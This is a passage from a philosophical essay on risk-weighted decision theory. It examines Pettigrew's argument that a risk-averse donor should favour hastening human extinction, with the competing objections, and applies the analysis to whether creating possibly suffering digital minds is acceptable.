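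It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues set this problem aside for the sake of argument, but it would be a practical one for a company already running systems that might be digital minds. For such a company, doing nothing could mean leaving the systems on or giving them no more electricity. In the original gamble with the certain baseline, if abstaining is the default, the proportional hazards function values creating the minds at −2.28, so the company should not create them. If running the minds is the default, stopping has a 99% chance of making things worse by 1 and a 1% chance of making them better by 10. The same function values stopping at −0.97, so the company should keep the minds running. If the company applied the function to the outcomes themselves rather than to changes from the default, it would abstain in both cases.

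## The argument that risk aversion favours an empty future

A chooser who abstains gives up a future that would probably contain flourishing minds to avoid a small risk of vast suffering. Pettigrew asks whether the same reasoning applies to humanity. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent global priorities are ensuring a long future and improving the lives people will lead in it. Longtermists usually argue that such work has more expected value than anything else a donor could fund. Pettigrew accepts their view of what makes a future good but replaces expected utility with Buchak's rule. He finds that a moderately risk-averse donor should then pay to hasten human extinction rather than to prevent it.

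### Pettigrew's four futures

The unit of value in the model is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live like that for a billion years, which gives a total of 10¹⁹. The long miserable future lasts as long and is as bad as the happy one is good, so its value is −10¹⁹. Extinction within a century is worth 10⁴. A middling future, either long and mediocre or shorter and happier, is worth 10¹¹, the same as ten extraordinary years for each of ten billion people.

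| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 100 in 10 million | 0.32 in 10 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

The donor can give to one of two imaginary charities or keep the money. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to how likely they already were.

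The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected utility. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so making survival more likely adds 100 times as much probability to the best outcome as to the worst. The donation adds about a billion units of expected utility. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add about seven thousand years of life.

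With r(p) = p^1.5, the order reverses. On his figures, a donation to the Happy Future Fund gains 4.8 million units from the happy future and 1.5 million from the middling one, but loses 15.2 million from the miserable one. The donation is therefore about 8.9 million units worse than keeping the money, while giving it to the Quiet End Foundation is about 8.9 million units better than keeping it.

### Where the result holds and where it fails

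Pettigrew tries other values for the chance of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 and the 1 in 50 that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave in 2022. The Quiet End Foundation stays ahead at every value he tries, for every power function with k of at least 1.5. It also stays ahead when he varies how much a donation can change the risk, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

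Two other tests go less well for it. The happy future might contain art, science and other achievements that are good in themselves, with nothing equally bad to match them in the miserable future. With k = 1.5, hastening extinction is better only if these goods multiply the happy future's value by no more than about 2.5. With k = 1.6 the limit is about 8. (Recomputing the model gives slightly higher limits, 2.9 and 9.)

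In the other test, both charities spend some of the money on improving the future if there is one. In effect, each doubles the chance of the happy future and divides the chance of the miserable one by some number n. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher almost as soon as n starts to rise. With k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and with k = 2 it still ranks higher at n = 9. Pettigrew acknowledges that the ranking is then very sensitive to the donor's exact degree of risk aversion.

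His tests hold the value of the middling future fixed at 10¹¹, though this value matters more than any of the quantities he varies. If that future lasts the full billion years, this value makes an average year of life worth a hundred-millionth of an extraordinary one. If instead ten billion people at a time live for another 20,000 years, each a hundredth as happy as people in the best future, the middling future is worth 2 × 10¹². That is only a five-millionth of the value of the best future, but it makes preventing extinction better for every power function with k below about 69. Because the middling future has a probability of 99%, no moderate risk function reduces its weight much.

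The chance of misery matters almost as much. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, k would have to exceed 200 for hastening extinction to rank higher. Pettigrew's result therefore requires that a miserable future is not too unlikely and that an ordinary human future is worth almost nothing compared with the extremes.

### Why the verdict changes

The verdict changes at the value of k where the gain and loss from a small shift towards survival are equal. The gain from the happy future is proportional to 10¹⁹ × (10⁻⁵)^k, or 10^(19 − 5k). The loss from the miserable future is proportional to 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁷, or 10¹². These are equal when 19 − 5k = 12, so k = 1.4. Including the middling future raises the threshold to about 1.41.

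The table of weights shows that the donor reaches her verdict mainly because she discounts a very good but improbable outcome. Her extra concern about misery plays a minor part. Going from expected utility to k = 1.5 raises the weight of misery by half, but divides the weight of the happy future by 316. If she kept the happy future at its full probability, she would have to multiply the weight of misery by about 100 to reach the same verdict.

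When k is above 1, a power function removes a larger share of an outcome's weight the less likely the outcome is, and that share approaches 100% because the function's slope falls to zero at p = 0. The exponential function with r(½) = 1/6 leaves every probability at least 13% of its weight. A donor with that function is much more cautious about a coin flip than one with k = 1.5, yet she values a donation to the Happy Future Fund at about 105 million units.

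An exponential risk function favours the Quiet End Foundation only if the donor cares about the worse half of the possible outcomes more than ten times as much as the better half, which is more than double Buchak's suggested limit of five. With a power function, caring 1.7 times as much is enough.

The other functions with r(½) = 1/6 also give conflicting verdicts. Expected shortfall, the power function and proportional hazards favour hastening extinction. The jump function favours preventing it, because it agrees with expected utility when vast misery is possible under every option.

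### When the result carries over to digital minds

Pettigrew thinks that including artificial intelligences and simulated minds is unlikely to change his conclusion. It would add flourishing minds to the happy future but also suffering minds to the miserable one. If this multiplied every value by the same factor, no ranking would change. He adds that early extinction would probably come before artificial minds existed in large numbers. Counting them would then raise the value of the happy and middling futures and lower that of the miserable one, but it wouldn't change the value of extinction. He says this would widen the Quiet End Foundation's lead.

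That last claim holds only if digital minds multiply the middling future's value by roughly the same factor as the extremes. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice if the factor for the middling future is about seven times the factor for the extremes. A large population of modestly contented digital minds could easily meet that condition.

Pettigrew also warns that a trend towards better human lives may not extend to other beings. Average human well-being has risen greatly over the past few centuries, but the well-being of livestock has plummeted while their numbers have soared. People might treat artificial minds the same way. This is a reason to think vast suffering is more likely than his 99-to-1 odds allow, which would strengthen the case for abstention under expected utility too.

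His argument also applies to creating digital minds if vast flourishing is unlikely. In each row of the next table, flourishing is 99 or 100 times as likely as suffering that is as bad as the flourishing is good, and the remaining probability goes to outcomes no better than abstaining. The last column gives the k above which someone with a power risk function should abstain.

| Chance of flourishing | Chance of suffering | Abstain if k is above |
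|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 18 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |

The gamble with a large chance of flourishing belongs in the first two rows, where Pettigrew's argument gives almost no support to abstention. If someone expects digital minds to have neutral or mildly pleasant lives, with only a small chance of a vast flourishing civilization, her gamble belongs nearer the bottom. Her verdict could still change if the mildly pleasant lives had enough total value.

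### The argument premise by premise

A model cannot show what anyone morally ought to do. Pettigrew gets from the calculation to a moral conclusion in four steps:

1. The morally correct choice for a person is the one that the correct decision theory requires, when she applies it with some attitudes of her own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
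3. In moral choices she should use her own probabilities and her own attitude to risk, as long as they are rational and reasonable, but the utilities should measure moral value.
4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who does this will find that the Quiet End Foundation is the best option.

It follows that the morally correct choice for such a person is to support the Quiet End Foundation. (A second argument extends the conclusion to everyone, by replacing the donor's attitude to risk with those of the people her choice affects.)

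The first premise reflects Pettigrew's view that consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by how good their results are, needs to be combined with a decision theory. A consequentialist theory ranks outcomes but doesn't specify how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Someone who believes that morality forbids ending humanity, however good the results, would reject this premise.

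Pettigrew discusses one such duty, which we might owe to earlier generations who made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would continue. He answers that they wanted humanity to continue in a good way, so we would not wrong them by preventing a universally miserable future. His answer does not address the much larger chance that the future would not be miserable.

The fourth premise fails under modest changes to either Pettigrew's figures or the power function. The second and third premises need separate treatment because they matter for digital minds even if his figures are wrong.

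### Whether Buchak's rule is the right theory

The textbook chapter *Risk* gives a simple argument for expected utility, which is that a good decision rule should consider everything an act might bring about and weigh the outcomes in proportion to their probability. Buchak accepts the first requirement but rejects the second, so the argument needs further support. Clatterbuck and colleagues sort the arguments for expected utility into those that derive it from axioms of rational choice and those that appeal to its practical benefits in the long run. The long-run arguments are weak when a single event determines what happens to all the minds.

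The most important axiom is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect which of them is better. Defenders of Buchak's theory see nothing wrong with the common Allais choices, which violate the principle, but a violation involving digital minds is harder to accept.

Suppose a research project has a 1% chance of making digital minds possible. If it succeeds, creating them will have a 99% chance of flourishing worth 1 and a 1% chance of suffering worth −1. A developer with r(p) = p² values creating the minds at 0.96 once the project has succeeded. But suppose she has to decide today what to do if it succeeds. A plan to create the minds then has a 0.99% chance of flourishing and a 0.01% chance of suffering, so it is worth

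−1 + 0.9999² + 0.0099² = −0.0001.

She should therefore plan to abstain, because the 99% chance that the project fails and her plan makes no difference also makes flourishing very unlikely. If the project succeeds, she will want to abandon the plan, although she will have learned nothing about how the minds would fare. This conflict disappears only if the project's chance of success is above about 2%.

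She could bind herself in advance or resolve to keep to the plan. Buchak's defenders can also say that today's choice is about the whole gamble, including the likely failure, and that people may care about how its possible outcomes are spread. But once the project has succeeded, it is hard to see why its earlier chance of failure should count against creating minds that will almost certainly flourish.

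Similar conflicts can make information unwelcome. Suppose a developer could run a free test for hidden suffering in a proposed design. The risk is currently 1%, and the test is equally likely to lower it to 0.8% or raise it to 1.2%. Flourishing would be worth 1 and suffering −45. A developer with k = 2 would create the minds if the risk fell and abstain if it rose.

| Plan | Chance of suffering | Chance of flourishing | REU with k = 2 |
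|---|---|---|---|
| Create without testing | 1% | 99% | 0.08 |
| Abstain without testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then decide | 0.4% | 49.6% | −0.11 |

The test is the worst of the three plans, even though it costs nothing and lowers the chance of suffering by more than half. It also halves the chance of flourishing, and r(p) = p² gives that smaller chance much less weight. A risk-averse developer who could not commit to ignoring the result would rather create the minds without testing, which is the opposite of what most people mean by caution.

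As is well known, Buchak's theory can have this effect. According to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, Buchak defends such choices by arguing that free information risks being misleading. This test does carry that risk, since a bad result would lead the developer to give up minds that had a 98.8% chance of flourishing. Still, an expected utility maximizer would never mind seeing the result of a free test, and that seems an advantage for someone trying to make digital minds safely.

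Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that the theory can even give a person reason to avoid acquiring a useful power. In their example, civilizations on two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both become dystopias. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. A chooser with r(p) = p² would reject this gamble on either planet. Humanity can end itself now, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent the other civilization too, and then end itself whether or not the technology works.

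Ending humanity now leaves the other planet with a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −2. Waiting leaves a 35% chance of utopia, a 15% chance of dystopia and a 50% chance that both planets are empty, worth −15.5. So the chooser should not wait, even though waiting might let her prevent a gamble she considers unacceptable. Waiting cuts the weight of utopia by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.1225, but the weight of dystopia by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.2775. Unlike a test, the technology cannot be misleading, so Buchak's defence does not cover this case.

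### A rival theory of risk aversion

Someone can think risk aversion is rational and still reject Buchak's rule. Williamson and Bottomley object that the rule violates Betweenness, the axiom that a person who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and letting chance decide which one they get.

The gamble on digital minds gives a simple violation. With k = 2 and a 1% risk of catastrophe, a chooser is indifferent between creating and abstaining when the stake ratio is about 49.25. If she lets a fair coin decide, there is a 0.5% chance of suffering and a 49.5% chance of flourishing. With G = 1, the coin flip is worth about −0.25 to her, so she would give something up to avoid it, even though she considers the two options equally good.

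Williamson and Bottomley's own theory, weighted-linear utility, satisfies Betweenness. It reduces an outcome's weight according to how good the outcome is, and does not reduce it further for being unlikely. If flourishing has probability q, suffering has probability s and everything else is as good as abstaining, the critical stake ratio is

(q/s) × v(G)/v(−B),

where v is again the weight that depends on an outcome's value. Only the ratio of q to s matters. A gamble with a 99% chance of flourishing and a 1% chance of suffering gets the same verdict as one in which both chances are a thousand times smaller. With equal stakes, the chooser abstains in either case only if v gives suffering more than 99 times the weight of flourishing. Under Buchak's rule with a power function, the k required falls from 69 to about 1.6 when both chances shrink that much.

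This rival theory therefore removes the main cause of Pettigrew's result while still allowing risk aversion. It could support hastening extinction only if its weights were very steep. People have a reason to prefer this theory if they think the small chance of a happy future should count in proportion to the small chance of a miserable one.

Pettigrew himself once defended expected utility theory against Buchak, arguing in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) that it can accommodate every preference that her theory can. If so, a risk-averse person may still be maximizing expected utility, with utilities that reflect her feelings about risk. But the argument about extinction takes its utilities from a theory of moral value, so they can't be adjusted to fit those feelings. The dispute would then depend on the third premise.

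### Whether moral value belongs in the formula

The third premise combines a personal attitude to risk with an impersonal measure of value, so two donors who agree on every fact and every value can have opposite duties. The donor with k = 1.3 ought to fund efforts to prevent extinction, while the donor with k = 1.5 ought to fund efforts to cause it. Such a difference would be unremarkable if they were choosing their own holidays, but it is stranger here because each choice would affect everyone who might ever live.

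The conflict between the donors would disappear if morality determined the attitude to risk as well as the utilities. That would still leave open which attitude is correct, and risk neutrality would be one candidate. A consequentialist who thinks only the goodness of outcomes matters is not thereby committed to weighing their probabilities in Buchak's way.

Another objection is that applying the formula to total well-being can override what everyone affected wants. In Pettigrew's example, Ann is risk-neutral, Bob has a power risk function with k = 1.4, and a coin toss decides the outcome.

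| | Option A, heads | Option A, tails | Option B, heads | Option B, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 12 | −8 |
| Total | 12 | −8 | 13 | −7 |

Ann prefers A because it gives her an expected 2 instead of a certain 1. Bob also prefers A because the gamble in B is worth about −0.42 to him. But the total is higher under B however the coin lands, so a chooser who applies Buchak's rule to the total must choose B even though Ann and Bob both prefer A.

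Pettigrew replies that B is certain to produce the larger total, so expected utility also chooses B, as does any plausible rule applied to totals. That seems right, so the example can't favour expected utility over Buchak's theory. It does raise doubts about using the total at all when the people affected have different attitudes to risk.

The objector might instead claim that the mere existence of intelligent beings is good, which would make both long futures better and extinction less appealing. Pettigrew replies that we value people's existence because of what they could do, such as loving one another and making art, and that this potential is never fulfilled in the miserable future. The objector might also say that people want humanity to survive. Pettigrew similarly replies that they want it to survive in a good state, so a miserable future would thwart their preferences and be even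 worse.

His view of potential applies to digital minds. A mind capable of great happiness that spends its existence in pain does not seem better off for having that capacity. But a happy digital civilization might produce knowledge or art that has value beyond its members' happiness. A chooser who believes this should include that value in G, which lowers the stake ratio.

### Reducing the chance of misery directly

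Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that Pettigrew's conclusion would not follow even if strong risk aversion were justified. Their first objection is that a donor who fears a miserable future can work to prevent what might cause it, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to shift the probability to middling and happy futures than to extinction. This holds for every attitude to risk, because those futures are better than extinction.

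On Pettigrew's figures, the donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of misery by only about one in a trillion, since it makes a long future of any kind slightly less likely. With k = 1.5, a project would do as much good by moving only about 0.6 in a trillion of probability from the miserable future to the middling one. But threats of misery may be hard to remove for good, because they could return over a billion years, a difficulty Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge. There may be no direct project as cost-effective as the imaginary charity.

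Their second objection is that the imaginary charity has no realistic counterpart. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect it to succeed. Any attempt likely to work would involve violence or disaster, and if it failed, the survivors could face more conflict and be less able to cooperate.

In Pettigrew's model, a very small side effect of this kind is enough to reverse the verdict. With k = 1.5, a donation that raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 stops being worthwhile if it also raises the chance of misery by more than about 0.6 in a trillion, which is about a seventeen-millionth of the added chance of extinction. It is hard to imagine anyone being confident that a real attempt would stay below that limit.

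### Which objections apply to never creating minds

A developer can abstain from creating digital minds without killing anyone or using violence. So the second objection, about the means of bringing about extinction, does not apply to a single chooser who controls whether the minds will exist.

A worldwide ban on creating digital minds could make vast suffering more likely. Suppose that without a ban someone is sure to create digital minds, with a 1% chance of vast suffering and a 99% chance of flourishing. If a ban lowered the chance of creation to 10% but left the work to secretive developers with a 20% risk of causing vast suffering, the chance of suffering would rise to 2% and the chance of flourishing would fall to 8%. The ban would then be worse than no ban under every attitude to risk. Whether real bans would have this effect is an empirical question, and a ban that everyone obeyed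 would avoid the problem.

The objection about directly reducing misery applies only in part. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh compare ways of achieving the same reduction. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation removes about a hundred-thousandth of the risk of misery, and other projects might remove as much. If one developer controls whether digital minds will exist, abstaining removes the whole risk, whereas research into their welfare probably can't. The developer has to compare abstention with a gamble that still has some chance of catastrophe, so her risk function matters again.

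A partial reduction in risk may be enough, though. With k = 2 and a stake ratio of 60, the developer should abstain at a 1% risk but create the minds if she can lower it to 0.8%. A developer with the proportional hazards function might need a reduction that no research could provide.

She can also decide not to build digital minds this decade, work on the risk in the meantime, and leave the choice open for the next decade. Extinction rules this out because it removes the people who might have made the future better.

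There may also be less to lose by abstaining than the model assumes. Many people believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life but that failing to create a happy one deprives nobody. Someone who gives no value to the happiness of merely possible minds should count only benefits to existing people in G. If there are none, G is 0 and she should abstain at any positive risk of suffering, even under expected utility, so she doesn't need risk aversion to favour a future without digital minds. The same reasoning applies to human extinction only with qualification, because existing people would lose their lives or their hopes for their children.

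### The charge of absurdity

Many readers will think that an argument for hastening human extinction must contain a mistake, most likely in Buchak's theory. In Pettigrew's model, the miserable future has a probability of one in 10 million, and a wonderful future is 100 times as likely. Most people would consider it insane to end humanity to avoid that risk. If a theory designed to accommodate ordinary caution recommends this to a moderately cautious person, perhaps it misrepresents caution.

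Pettigrew replies that expected utility also has consequences people find absurd when the stakes are astronomical. On his figures, it implies that raising the chance of the long happy future by one in 100 billion is better than saving a million young children today. He also suggests that people may reject the conclusion about extinction because they care about more than total happiness. If so, their reaction is not evidence against Buchak's rule.

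Neither reply fully answers the charge. Buchak's theory appeals largely because it agrees with ordinary judgments such as the Allais choices, so clashes with ordinary judgment weaken it more than they weaken expected utility theory, which the sure-thing principle also supports. And many people with richer views of value than hedonism could accept the values in the model, since they need only think that the worst futures would be about as bad as the best would be good.

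A better defence of Buchak's theory is that it recommends hastening extinction only when combined with a power function and figures that make a middling future worth almost nothing. Someone who finds the recommendation absurd can reject either of those instead of the theory. A critic could answer that the theory permits the power function, and that the recommendation would remain absurd even if the figures were exactly right. But expected utility would also favour extinction if a miserable future were more likely than an equally great happy one. The recommendation seems absurd because it holds even when the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, and people's intuitions about a middling future with almost no value are probably not very reliable.

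Pettigrew expects many readers to take his argument as a refutation of the longtermists' values or of their consequentialism, but he remains agnostic about which step to reject. He hopes the paper won't lead anyone to redirect their donations or give up effective altruism. In the version published in 2024, he adds that the conclusion seems wrong to him, though he can't identify the mistake.

The charge of absurdity is much weaker when the empty future is one without digital minds. Few people think it insane to avoid creating such minds because they might suffer, and most of Caviola and Saad's respondents favoured a temporary moratorium. Part of the difference is surely that human extinction would harm existing people so much. People may also find it easier to imagine what the loss of humanity would mean than to care about the absence of minds that have never existed. If flourishing digital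 minds would matter as much as flourishing people, this second reaction may be a bias, and people's willingness to accept not creating digital minds would then be poor evidence that it is right.

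## Which risk function should be used when choosing for others

A developer who creates digital minds takes a risk that will fall mainly on those minds. If she uses her own risk function, whether the gamble is acceptable depends on who happens to be deciding. She could instead look for one that she can justify to everyone who would live with the result, perhaps starting with the attitudes to risk that people actually have.

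### What experiments find

The best-known measurements are in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. They had 25 graduate students choose between sums of money for certain and gambles with stated probabilities, which ran from 1% to 99%. From these choices they worked out the certain sum that each student valued as highly as each gamble. For gambles with prizes and no losses, the median answers roughly fit the curve

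r(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

The next table compares this curve with the power function that meets Buchak's suggested limit on caution, r(½) = 1/6.

| Chance of the prize | Weight on Tversky and Kahneman's curve | Weight with the power function, k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 0.0007% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 42% | 16.7% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 97.4% |

The curve is a reversed S, steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Someone whose risk function has this shape overweights chances below about a third and underweights higher ones. She may well buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Her risk function isn't convex throughout, so she isn't risk-avoidant in Buchak's sense.

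She is much less cautious about a coin flip than someone at Buchak's limit, but more cautious about a remote catastrophe. Her curve gives a 1% chance of vast suffering a weight of 8.8%, while the power function gives it 2.6%, so the critical stake ratios are about 10 and 38. If we extend her curve to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, her critical ratio is about 2,800, compared with 387,000 for the power function.

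Tversky and Kahneman's own theory treats losses separately from gains. It gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of only about 4%, but counts each loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Ignoring the slight curvature in how the theory values money, these two effects together again give a critical stake ratio of about 10. Part of that caution comes from loss aversion and part from probability weighting, whereas in Buchak's theory all of it comes from the risk function.

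Larger studies have found similar patterns, with wide variation between people. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality: Uncovering Heterogeneity in Probability Distortion*, analysed the choices of 448 people in Switzerland and China. About 80% clearly did not weight outcomes by their probability, and the other 20% behaved almost like expected value maximizers. L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) ran experiments with nearly 3,000 students in 30 countries for *All Over the Map*. In every country, attitudes to risk depended on how likely the prize was.

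We can learn little from these experiments about catastrophes with a probability well below 1%. The highest chance of winning in L'Haridon and Vieider's gambles, short of certainty, was seven in eight. Finding a weight for a one-in-a-million catastrophe means extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, and the answer then depends on the formula. Another popular formula, from the economist Drazen Prelec, is r(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α = 0.65, a typical value, its critical stake ratio is about 19 at ε = 1% and about 7,900 at one in a million.

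Most of the stakes were also modest sums of money. Pettigrew cites one study that used health outcomes, but it tested the Allais choices and did not measure a whole curve. Choices outside the laboratory, such as whether to insure against floods, involve rarer and more serious losses. But as Neth points out, the odds a person will accept depend both on how likely she thinks an event is and on how much weight she gives that probability, so her decision to buy insurance doesn't reveal either one separately.

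Even a perfect measurement of how people choose for themselves would not settle whether we should choose for them in the same way. Some of the measured pattern may reflect people's mistakes. Buchak thinks that people estimate probabilities badly and are wrong to change their choices when someone merely redescribes the options, but she sees nothing irrational in caring a great deal about unlikely bad outcomes.

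### Buchak's Risk Principle

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends the Risk Principle, a rule for choosing on someone else's behalf. Under this rule, we should use the person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that she has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Buchak counts an attitude as rational if it is consistent, but as reasonable only if it also strikes a sensible balance between avoiding bad outcomes and pursuing good ones.

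Mogensen retells the case Buchak uses to support the principle. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain with a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that if we don't know how he feels about risk, we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

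To see what "very unlikely" could mean, let complete relief be worth 0, mild pain −1, moderate pain −2 and intense pain −3. Someone who maximizes expected utility would apply heat if the chance of a pulled muscle was below 50%. With the power function at Buchak's limit, the chance would have to be below about a third, and with the proportional hazards function at the same limit, below about a fifth.

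Buchak's reason for the principle is that nobody could fault us for following it. We can justify imposing a risk that no reasonable person would reject. But if some reasonable people would reject it, someone who ends up badly off can complain that we gambled with her welfare in a way she would never have accepted. Other preferences work differently, so if most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a good enough reason to buy it for a friend whose tastes we don't know. Buchak denies that a majority in favour of a risk would be a good enough reason to take it on his behalf if we knew that a sizable minority would refuse.

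A person who ends up well off might complain that she could have done even better if we had been less cautious. Buchak thinks this complaint has no force. She admits she doesn't know why, but says our practices treat exposing people to risk differently from being too cautious on their behalf. If the rear seatbelts in her car were broken, she would need her passengers' permission to drive them anyway. She wouldn't need their permission to be late because she was fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

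Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are not convinced that such cases support extra weight for cautious attitudes. They suggest that a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people without their consent would explain our intuitions more naturally. It would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient even if she doesn't know his attitude to risk, and why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since no harm can result.

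They don't claim that this duty exists. If it does, it might count against creating digital minds, who cannot consent to being created, and this argument would not require a risk function. But the duty would also count against having children, at least if the chance of a miserable life is significant, so its defenders would have to explain when creating someone is still permissible.

### From future people to digital minds

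Buchak extends the principle to climate policy, where we know little about the attitudes of the people most affected. In her example, an "industrious" policy allows unlimited carbon emissions and a precautionary policy limits them.

| Policy | Result for future people | Result for present people |
|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% chance of −10,000, otherwise 500 | 5% chance of −1,000, otherwise 500 |
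| Precautionary | 1% chance of −10,000, otherwise 0 | 1% chance of −1,000, otherwise 0 |

For future people, the industrious policy has an expected utility of −25 and the precautionary policy −100. With the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, the values become about −764 and −248, so the precautionary policy is better for them. Present people do better under the industrious policy with either risk function. Buchak argues that we should assume future people are very risk-avoidant, and that their preference should prevail because there are at least as many of them as present people and they have more at stake.

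The verdict in her example requires much less caution than the principle demands. The two policies differ little in expected utility compared with a disaster worth −10,000, and any power function with k above about 1.18 favours the precautionary policy for future people. The example therefore can't be used to decide between the most cautious reasonable attitude and a mild one.

She also considers whether we could assume that future people's attitudes resemble ours. She answers that a small group can speak for a larger one only if the larger group has authorized it or the smaller group is a representative sample. Future people haven't authorized us, and we have no good evidence that their attitudes match ours. Both points apply at least as strongly to digital minds, which might differ from us far more than our descendants will.

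### What a limit set at a coin flip leaves open

The principle gives no verdict until someone specifies which attitudes to risk are reasonable. Buchak suggests a limit of caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, but she calls this very speculative and says it is far more cautious than most people are. As partial support, she mentions a study in which people choosing how to distribute medical benefits gave roughly this much extra weight to the worse-off half of the patients. But that study is about fairness between people, and someone could favour the worst-off without being cautious about her own prospects.

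Buchak illustrates the limit with r(p) = p^2.5, which gives 82% of the weight to the worst half of the outcomes, 12% to the worst 5% and 2.5% to the worst 1%. The 2.5% figure depends on the choice of a power function. Other convex functions at the same limit give a 1% catastrophe a weight of anything from 1.7% to 67%, so the example does not show that a weight much above 2.5% is unreasonable.

Buchak defines the default attitude by taking, at each probability, the lowest value that any reasonable risk function has there. If the limit at ½ were the only restriction on convex functions, this procedure would combine the most cautious parts of different functions. The default would follow expected shortfall below ½ and the jump function above it. Its slope would fall from 5/3 just below ½ to 1/3 just above, so it wouldn't be convex, although Buchak tentatively assumes that the default is convex.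 It would also be more cautious overall than any attitude in the set.

She does rule out maximin, because it gives no weight to what she calls venturesomeness, the aim of making good outcomes very good. The jump function with b = 1/3 gives that aim some weight, since a third of its value comes from expected utility.

Buchak's other example of excessive caution doesn't exclude the jump function either. Success in music is worth 10, success in law is worth 1 and failure in either is worth 0. She says it would be unreasonable to choose law with a 99% chance of success over music with a 98% chance. This rules out only functions for which r(0.98) is less than a tenth of r(0.99). With the jump function, music is worth 3.27 and law 0.33, so music is still the better choice. Because neither career is certain to succeed, the example doesn't test how much extra weight a person gives to certainty.

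A more useful limit would apply to gambles that are almost certain to succeed. For example, someone might think it unreasonable to value a 99% chance of $1 at less than 90 cents if every cent is worth the same.

### Pettigrew's hikers and the averaged risk function

Pettigrew's second argument for hastening extinction replaces the donor's attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of everyone her choice might affect.

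Pettigrew gives the example of eight mountaineers roped together below a dangerous section of a climb. The leader can't consult the others before deciding whether to go on, and if she falls, everyone will be badly hurt. They all agree on how good the summit would be and how bad the injuries would be, but three of them are cautious enough to want to descend, while five want to continue. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, which suggests that cautious people's attitudes should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them.

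He thinks Buchak's principle goes too far in that direction. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a risk, her principle would forbid us to take it for him, unless strong evidence counts as knowledge. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens believe the danger outweighs the benefits. He sees no need for special caution when nobody can be harmed, as when one of two friends must choose between a holiday that will be very good and one that may be merely good or wonderful.

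Pettigrew therefore proposes to combine the attitudes that people have, or that our evidence suggests they might have, with extra weight for the more risk-averse. If we don't know which population will exist, we should first combine the attitudes within each possible population and then combine the results, again favouring the cautious. He leaves the exact method open, but suggests a weighted average of the individual risk functions:

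R = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ,

where the weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more risk-averse people.

Suppose the climb has a 10% chance of a fall, reaching the summit is worth 1, descending is worth 0 and the injuries are worth −5. The five bold climbers are risk-neutral, and the three cautious ones have the power function at Buchak's limit. If everyone counts equally in the average, the group's critical stake ratio is 5.6. The climb's stake ratio is only 5, so the leader should continue. She should descend only if the cautious three get at least 48% of the total weight, rather than the 37.5% they have under equal weighting.

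Averaging people's risk functions also averages the weights they give to a catastrophe. When a catastrophe is very unlikely, risk-neutral people give it almost no weight, so a few people with extreme attitudes to risk can determine nearly all of the average. Each row of the next table shows a mix of 95% risk neutrality and 5% another attitude.

| Attitude with 5% of the weight | Critical stake ratio, ε = 1% | Critical stake ratio, ε = one in a million |
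|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 99 | 999,999 |
| Power, k = 2.585 | 92 | 927,000 |
| Proportional hazards, a = 0.263 | 40 | 756 |
| Maximin | 16 | 19 |

In the last row, where the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, maximin contributes 0.05 to the catastrophe weight and the other 95% of the group contributes less than 0.000001. The group should therefore refuse the gamble on digital minds at any stake ratio above about 19, even though almost all of its members would accept ratios up to nearly a million.

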